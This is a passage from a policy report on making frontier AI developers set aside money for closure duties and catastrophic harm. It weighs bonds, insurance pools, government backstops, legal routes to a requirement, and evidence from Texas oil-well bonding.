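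This rewards developers for making their systems safer, but it also rewards them for narrowly defining the harmful event that triggers a payout. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand higher returns when a developer defines that event badly. In their equation, however, investors accept a lower return when a payout is less likely. A developer could therefore save money by defining the event so narrowly that the bond almost never paid out, and investors would have no reason to object. A regulator should have to approve the definition on behalf of the people the bond is meant to protect.

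### Government backstops and the subsidy they can create

All these arrangements have limits, and the government may have to pay for losses above them. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. CSIS discusses roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, with federal money above that. If the pool held $20 billion, the government would pay $104.5 billion, or 84%, of a $125 billion loss the size of Hurricane Katrina's.

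A free government backstop can make companies less careful even if it never pays out. This weakens CSIS's argument that the backstop will never pay out, and so will cost nothing, if private insurance develops well. Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million a year and halves the 1-in-1,000 chance of a $125 billion loss. The measure is worth $62.5 million a year to society, but with the free backstop it saves insurers and developers only about $10 million a year, so they have no financial reason to pay for it. If the government charged a fee equal to its expected loss, the measure would also cut that fee by about $52 million, making it worth buying.

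The government may still bear the risk even if it refuses to set up a backstop. Trout argues that it can't credibly threaten to leave disaster victims without help or let a vital industry collapse. Developers can therefore already expect some public money after a catastrophe, without paying for it. An official scheme at least lets the government charge them a fee and set safety conditions in advance.

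The US federal backstop for terrorism insurance is an example of a government sharing losses without pricing them well. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, and major building projects stopped because lenders required the cover. Congress created the backstop in 2002. Insurers pay a deductible and a share of the losses above it, while the government pays most of the rest (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026, *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*). If total insured losses stay below a set level, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial insurance premiums.

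Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Surcharges after an attack return money to taxpayers, but the programme doesn't charge riskier businesses more beforehand. An AI backstop with the same design would do little to encourage safety.

Carpenter and colleagues would rather copy the programme's yearly planning exercise. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. In one scenario involving nuclear plants, the losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters may be much harder to predict, but argue that many of the losses would resemble ones insurers already model. Insuring against terrorism also looked hopeless in late 2001. The exercise would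 estimate the size of a loss but not its probability, so a government would still need something like Trout's survey to set a fee.

The law also has to define what counts as an AI catastrophe. CSIS cites a dispute over about $1.4 billion of insurance after the NotPetya cyberattack hit the drug company Merck in 2017. Merck and its insurers argued over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied, and settled only in January 2024. An unclear definition of an AI catastrophe could similarly leave victims waiting for years.

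| Scheme | Who pays victims | When companies pay | What sets the price | If the responsible company is sold or fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Insurers, then all reactor owners, then possibly taxpayers | Yearly premiums, and more after a large accident | Insurers' premiums and equal shares per reactor | Insurers and the other owners still pay |
| Capped liability | Insurers, up to the cap | Before a disaster | Insurers' risk models | Insurers pay if the policy covers late harm |
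| Government indemnity | Taxpayers | Before each training run | A survey of experts | The government's promise continues |
| Shared residual liability | The responsible developer, then its rivals | After a disaster | A formula for riskiness | Rivals pay if they can |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Yearly coupons | Investors and a safety index | The money is safe until the bond ends |
| Bonds for rogue behaviour | Investors | During the bond's term | Investors, using auditors' ratings | The money is safe until the bond ends |

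For the example developer, an industry pool with a priced government backstop is the most realistic arrangement, because bonds and private insurance are still far too small. If five members split a $20 billion pool equally, the developer's share would be $4 billion. If it could wait until after a disaster to pay, it might owe twice its year 6 revenue. A letter of credit for the full $4 billion would cost $60 million a year at the 1.5% rate used earlier, plus the cost of any collateral. The developer should arrange the letter of credit while it is financially healthy, and keep the $2.2 billion in its own trust for the obligations that trust already covers.

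### Harm that leaves nobody to pay

Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%. No payment scheme can compensate for extinction, because there would be no victims left to receive the money and no company or investor left to provide it. Trout notes that governments could not pay either.

A bond market can't usefully price the risk of extinction either, because investors have no financial reason to demand extra interest for a disaster that would kill them. Reti and Weil expect the safety index behind their bonds to make even extinction less likely, but it can do so only if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent the largest ones.

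A company can still pay for the risk in advance. Trout would charge it a fee before each training run. Weil, who co-wrote the bond proposal, had earlier suggested that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that indicated a danger of much larger ones. Trout objects that such accidents may be hard to identify, that courts' estimates would vary widely, and that developers might gain more from hiring better lawyers than from improving safety. His fee doesn't depend on an accident happening first, but it requires the government to put a price on human extinction.

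Charging developers in advance could fund safety research and make them more careful. But a rich enough developer could pay the fee and go ahead, however dangerous its plans were. A government that considers the risk unacceptable needs the power to stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

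## Requiring assurance from AI developers: legal routes, costs and effects

The example developer has no financial reason to lock up $2.2 billion while its rivals can spend the same money on chips, so someone has to require assurance, preferably from every frontier developer at once. Several bodies could impose that requirement, but each has power over different companies and would protect different people.

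### Who could impose the requirement

A statute has the widest reach. It can cover every developer that serves a country, give injured third parties a right to the money, and make payments into a trust harder for other creditors to undo. But a statute that only tells an agency to write rules may achieve nothing for decades, as happened after 1980 with businesses that handle hazardous substances. Legislators could avoid this by setting a minimum amount of assurance that applies until the agency chooses a better one.

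A regulator that issues licences can withhold them, as Wyoming could withhold the Kemmerer coal mine's permit. American AI developers face a less formal version of this control. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a framework published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Officials could require a developer to fund a trust before they allow a release, but the next administration could drop that condition if no law backed it.

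A court settlement needs no new law. The Bartz settlement created a fund for authors, and a settlement after Alpha's bankruptcy required the new owner of its mines to provide outside security. But a settlement binds only the companies that sign it, and it usually comes after the harm has happened.

A government can also set conditions for the companies it buys from. Builders, for example, often have to buy bonds that pay for finishing a project if they go out of business. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law includes a "procurement gate". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists this gate among the blueprint's most important requirements. Officials could add a funded closure plan to the conditions for selling AI to the government. This would work only on developers that want government contracts, and the contract would have to name the public as a beneficiary, or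 the money would protect only the government.

A stock exchange has the least power over developers, because a company can list elsewhere or stay private. Its rules exist mainly to protect investors. Anthropic warns investors about uninsured losses in its prospectus, but that doesn't help the people who would suffer those losses. An exchange could still help by requiring developers to publish their closure costs and the amount they have set aside.

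### What current laws and drafts require

Existing laws on frontier AI mostly concern testing and disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. As passed in 2025, neither requires a developer to buy insurance, post a bond or prove that it can pay for harm. Both rely on civil penalties, which don't compensate anyone a developer has injured.

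The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't require developers to have insurance either. It does generally require notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems, to have insurance.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that released its weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, so a fund for open models would have an end date, which it otherwise lacks.

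The institute's summary of the bill lists no requirement for insurance, a bond or proof of means, so victims could win a large judgment against a company with little money. If the example developer failed owing victims $1 billion under this bill, they would share the $0.2 billion left after secured loans with unsecured creditors owed another $6.4 billion, and would receive about $27 million. They would recover more if a richer developer had also contributed to the model.

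ARI's framework would have the government set safety standards, test models and, in an emergency, halt dangerous work, but it includes no financial assurance. It would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, while the example developer's duties last for 30 years after closure. Congress could add assurance to this framework, but would need to keep the trusts and their supervision in place after the rest of the law expired.

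The companies' own proposals don't ensure that money would be available for claims. OpenAI's blueprint would hold developers liable for severe harms without a blanket exemption, but Khan notes that it states this as a single principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard. Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026. Its main reported provisions concern evaluators, the government's power to block a model and the overriding of some state laws, none of which would secure that money.

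The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, but neither measure sets money aside for victims. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The government could use those standards to have the auditors check each developer's closure plan and cost estimate, which would at least show how large the unfunded liabilities are.

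### Security that data centres already provide

Electricity companies have moved faster than AI regulators. The utility AEP Ohio has to build expensive power lines for new data centres, and its other customers could have to pay for them if the data centres close or use less power than planned. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved special terms that it said protect other customers from the cost of underused investments (PUCO, 2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft had backed a rival settlement.

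AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centres of 25 megawatts or more. Customers sign contracts for eight years plus a start-up period of up to four, and pay for as much as 85% of the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it. The earlier tariff set this share at 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. Customers can leave early only once five years have passed since the start-up period, and must pay a fee equal to three years of minimum charges.

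When it signs, the customer must also provide a guarantee or collateral equal to half of the minimum charges for the whole contract. If those charges total $500 million, it must provide $250 million of security. It can avoid this only if it has ratings of at least A- and A3 from two credit agencies and holds more than ten times the required security in cash, or over $2.5 billion in this example.

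This test is much stricter than the one for coal mines. The federal coal rules would have let the example developer guarantee its whole $2.2 billion target itself. Under a test like AEP Ohio's, it would need $22 billion in cash to do the same, but its tangible assets other than chips and data centres came to $12 billion.

An AI regulator could copy the tariff's rules on transfers and subsidiaries. A customer can ask to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, but the recipient must also meet the collateral requirements. AEP Ohio adds up the demand of companies under common ownership, so an owner can't avoid the minimum charges by dividing a project among subsidiaries.

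The utility can use the contract to calculate what a customer owes, which makes its job easier than an AI regulator's would be. The security it requires also doesn't compensate people harmed by the models that run in the data centre. But the example shows that large technology projects can go ahead under rules that require money from them years in advance.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

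The best evidence on how assurance changes companies' behaviour comes from Texas, which passed a law in 2001 requiring every oil and gas producer to have a bond. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the way Texas introduced the requirement to measure its effects.

Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied for a licence, possibly decades earlier, so firms could not choose to comply late. In any month of that year, Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one.

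The rule pushed many small producers out of the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms that left each year, with years starting in March.

| Firms | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
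| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Boomhower estimates that the rule itself increased the share of firms leaving by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Some of these firms may have been about to leave anyway, since fewer firms than usual left the following year. Production fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms when each became subject to the rule. Licence renewals in the three years before and after had no measurable effect on production, so the renewal process probably did not cause the fall.

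Environmental results improved too. The number of unplugged wells abandoned each month by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 to about three. The number of abandoned wells per lease fell by 65%. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports no meaningful change in these violations among large drillers. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

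The environmental evidence is weaker than the evidence on exits and production. It mostly compares Texas before and after the change, so something else could have made drilling safer in those years. Boomhower checked the state's other new oil and gas rules and found they were mainly procedural. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51%, but still large.

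The bonds did much less to pay for plugging the wells that firms still abandoned. A company with 100 or more wells needed only a $250,000 bond, at most $2,500 a well, while plugging one cost $20,000 to $40,000, according to Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Environment Texas' *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020) reported that bonds from bankrupt companies covered less than 16% of the state's spending on plugging wells in fiscal 2015. Even a small bond can change behaviour, because a company with a bad record and little money has trouble finding anyone to issue it, but a bond must be much larger to pay for the clean-up.

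Much of the useful production continued under new owners. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 12.8% of the best leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 3.9% in adjacent years. But transfers can also help owners escape their obligations. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* describes a study of four states, including Texas, which found that transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. A bond rule therefore has to apply to buyers as strictly as to sellers.

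Texas had thousands of producers, most with revenue below $1 million a year, and the largest barely responded to the rule. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, most of them rich, so a similar rule for AI would probably do more to secure money for victims than to make the largest developers more careful.

### Whether inability to pay is the main problem

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the developers' finances. He estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of liability and property insurance in total. Because insurance could plausibly cover a liability of that size, he then asks which AI companies could pay one that arose suddenly.

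Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pass easily, because each has hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and yearly revenue. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might survive by raising more money, if the liability didn't deter their investors. He considered xAI safer than most start-ups because it had Elon Musk's backing and possibly owned valuable chips.

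These mid-2025 company figures are badly out of date. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, less than it now earns in two weeks. By late 2026 the company had enough cash to pay $20 billion outright, though this could change quickly if its revenue fell, because of its computing commitments.

Trout concludes that other pressures probably do more to make developers careless. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research has large upfront costs while rivals share the benefits. One company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the damage. Founders may also be too optimistic about their own products. Trout suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

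That is an intuition, but it fits the evidence from the largest Texas producers. It weakens the case for using assurance to make rich developers more careful, but not the case for using it to pay victims. Trout's test is whether a company could survive a shock today. At its peak, the example developer is worth $32 billion and could probably find $20 billion, but by year 6 it can't fully pay obligations of $2.2 billion.

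Trout, who works for an AI insurer, would require only frontier developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. He would bar them from using captive insurers and push them to form a mutual insurer. The mutual could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, which would address one of the pressures that a trust does not.

A single insurer could also become an obstacle to better safety. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry. Trout points out that an insurer covering every developer might then oppose higher standards, because they would make its customers easier to sue. Strict liability, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill, would remove this incentive.

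### What the locked-up money costs

If the example developer's capital costs 12% a year and its trust earns 4%, a full fund costs

$2.2 billion × (12% − 4%) = $176 million a year.

This is close to the earlier estimate, which assumed returns of 10% and 2%. It is 1.1% of the developer's peak revenue, but 8.8% of its revenue in year 6. The company also has to find the $2.2 billion itself.

The true cost may be lower for a company that can raise money easily. Investors ask for 12% partly because the AI business is risky, and the safe assets in the trust make the company's investments as a whole less risky. But a company that can't raise more money has to fund the trust with money it could have spent on chips or staff, and the missed opportunities could cost it more than $176 million.

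Without the trust, the people owed $2.2 billion would receive about $54 million if the developer failed, so the trust gives them about $2.15 billion more. On compensation alone, the trust is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above about 8% a year. The cheaper mix recommended earlier, with cash for duties and a letter of credit for claims, costs about $107 million a year and is worth its cost above about 5%. These thresholds leave out the harm prevented by guarding the weights and any extra care the developer takes.

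An annual failure risk of 5% to 8% is plausible for a young company that is losing money, but far too high for Alphabet or Microsoft. The case for setting aside cash is therefore weaker for the strongest companies. They could rely more on letters of credit, which banks should sell them cheaply, and switch to cash if their finances weakened.

### Small developers, relocation and pricing

The Texas exits support the objection that assurance shuts out small firms. Many of those firms had poor environmental records, but Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, accepts that the cost of collateral and paperwork can also exclude firms that do more good than harm. In AI, losing small developers could leave the market to a few large companies, which might then have less reason to compete on safety.

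A threshold can exempt most small companies. ARI's framework covers only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would have to update the computing figure, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. It should also count affiliated companies together, as AEP Ohio does.

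Khan warns that audits and tests could act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier. Financial assurance would add to their costs when they cross the threshold for requiring it. Phased payments would help. If a new frontier developer needed $30 million to close responsibly, it could pay $10 million a year for three years. Once full, the fund would cost the company $6.3 million a year, assuming a capital cost of 25% and a trust return of 4%. However, the fund would be only a third full after the first payment, when a start-up may be especially likely to fail.

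The amount should also depend on the liability. According to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), Utah recently began requiring larger bonds from oil companies with more low-producing or at-risk wells, while lower-risk operators can keep paying lower rates.

Another objection is that developers will move abroad. The Texas study offers no evidence on this, because oil wells can't be moved. A rule is harder to escape if it applies to everyone who sells AI in a country, wherever they train their models. The EU's product liability directive already works this way. The example developer probably wouldn't give up the American market to save 1.1% of its revenue. But a developer with few American customers might leave, and the rule would do little about a foreign company that publishes its model weights for free.

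The third objection is that nobody can price the risk. This is a problem for claims and catastrophes, but much less of one for the cost of guarding model weights and keeping records. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones. Insurers can still charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale or in riskier sectors, and refuse to cover companies without basic protections. Crude prices like these could discourage developers from releasing models too widely, though they would do less to make each model safer.

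Trout also argues that insurers have coped well with cyberattacks, which once looked similarly hard to price. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims, but that figure leaves out Merck's NotPetya claim, which was on its property policies. Trout himself finds that insurers handle recognised risks much better than risks they haven't thought of, which frontier AI could easily produce.

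### A checklist for judging a scheme

A regulator or legislator can use these questions to test a proposed scheme before a developer needs it.

| Question | A sound answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What creates the duty to pay? | A statute or licence with a minimum amount already in force | An agency has the power to write rules but no deadline |
| Which obligations does the money cover? | A written list, with separate accounts for duties and claims | One fund for "AI harm" |
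| Who estimates the cost? | An independent expert, every year, using an outside contractor's prices | The company, in a confidential estimate |
| What return does the estimate assume? | About 2% after inflation | Whatever rate makes the fund look full |
| Who holds the money? | An independent trustee, or a bank the regulator can draw on before its promise ends | The company, or an insurer it controls |
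| When will the fund be full? | Within about three years, while revenue is still strong | When profits allow, or once the company is in trouble |
| What happens in a sale? | The fund is full before shareholders receive the price | The buyer takes the models and leaves the claims behind |
| What happens in bankruptcy? | Creditors can't reach the money until the obligations end | The company can withdraw money when it chooses |
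| Who will do the work? | A named custodian that practises the takeover every year | A trustee with money but no engineers |
| Who takes over at the end of the term? | A public body that has agreed to a price and an inspection | Nobody, or a public body that must accept whatever is left |
| Who pays for losses above the fund? | An industry pool, then a government that charges for the risk | A free government guarantee |
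| Does being careful save the company money? | Safer developers pay less or get more back | Every developer pays the same rate |
| How does the scheme treat small developers? | Payments depend on their liabilities and start gradually | The full bill arrives on the day they cross a threshold |
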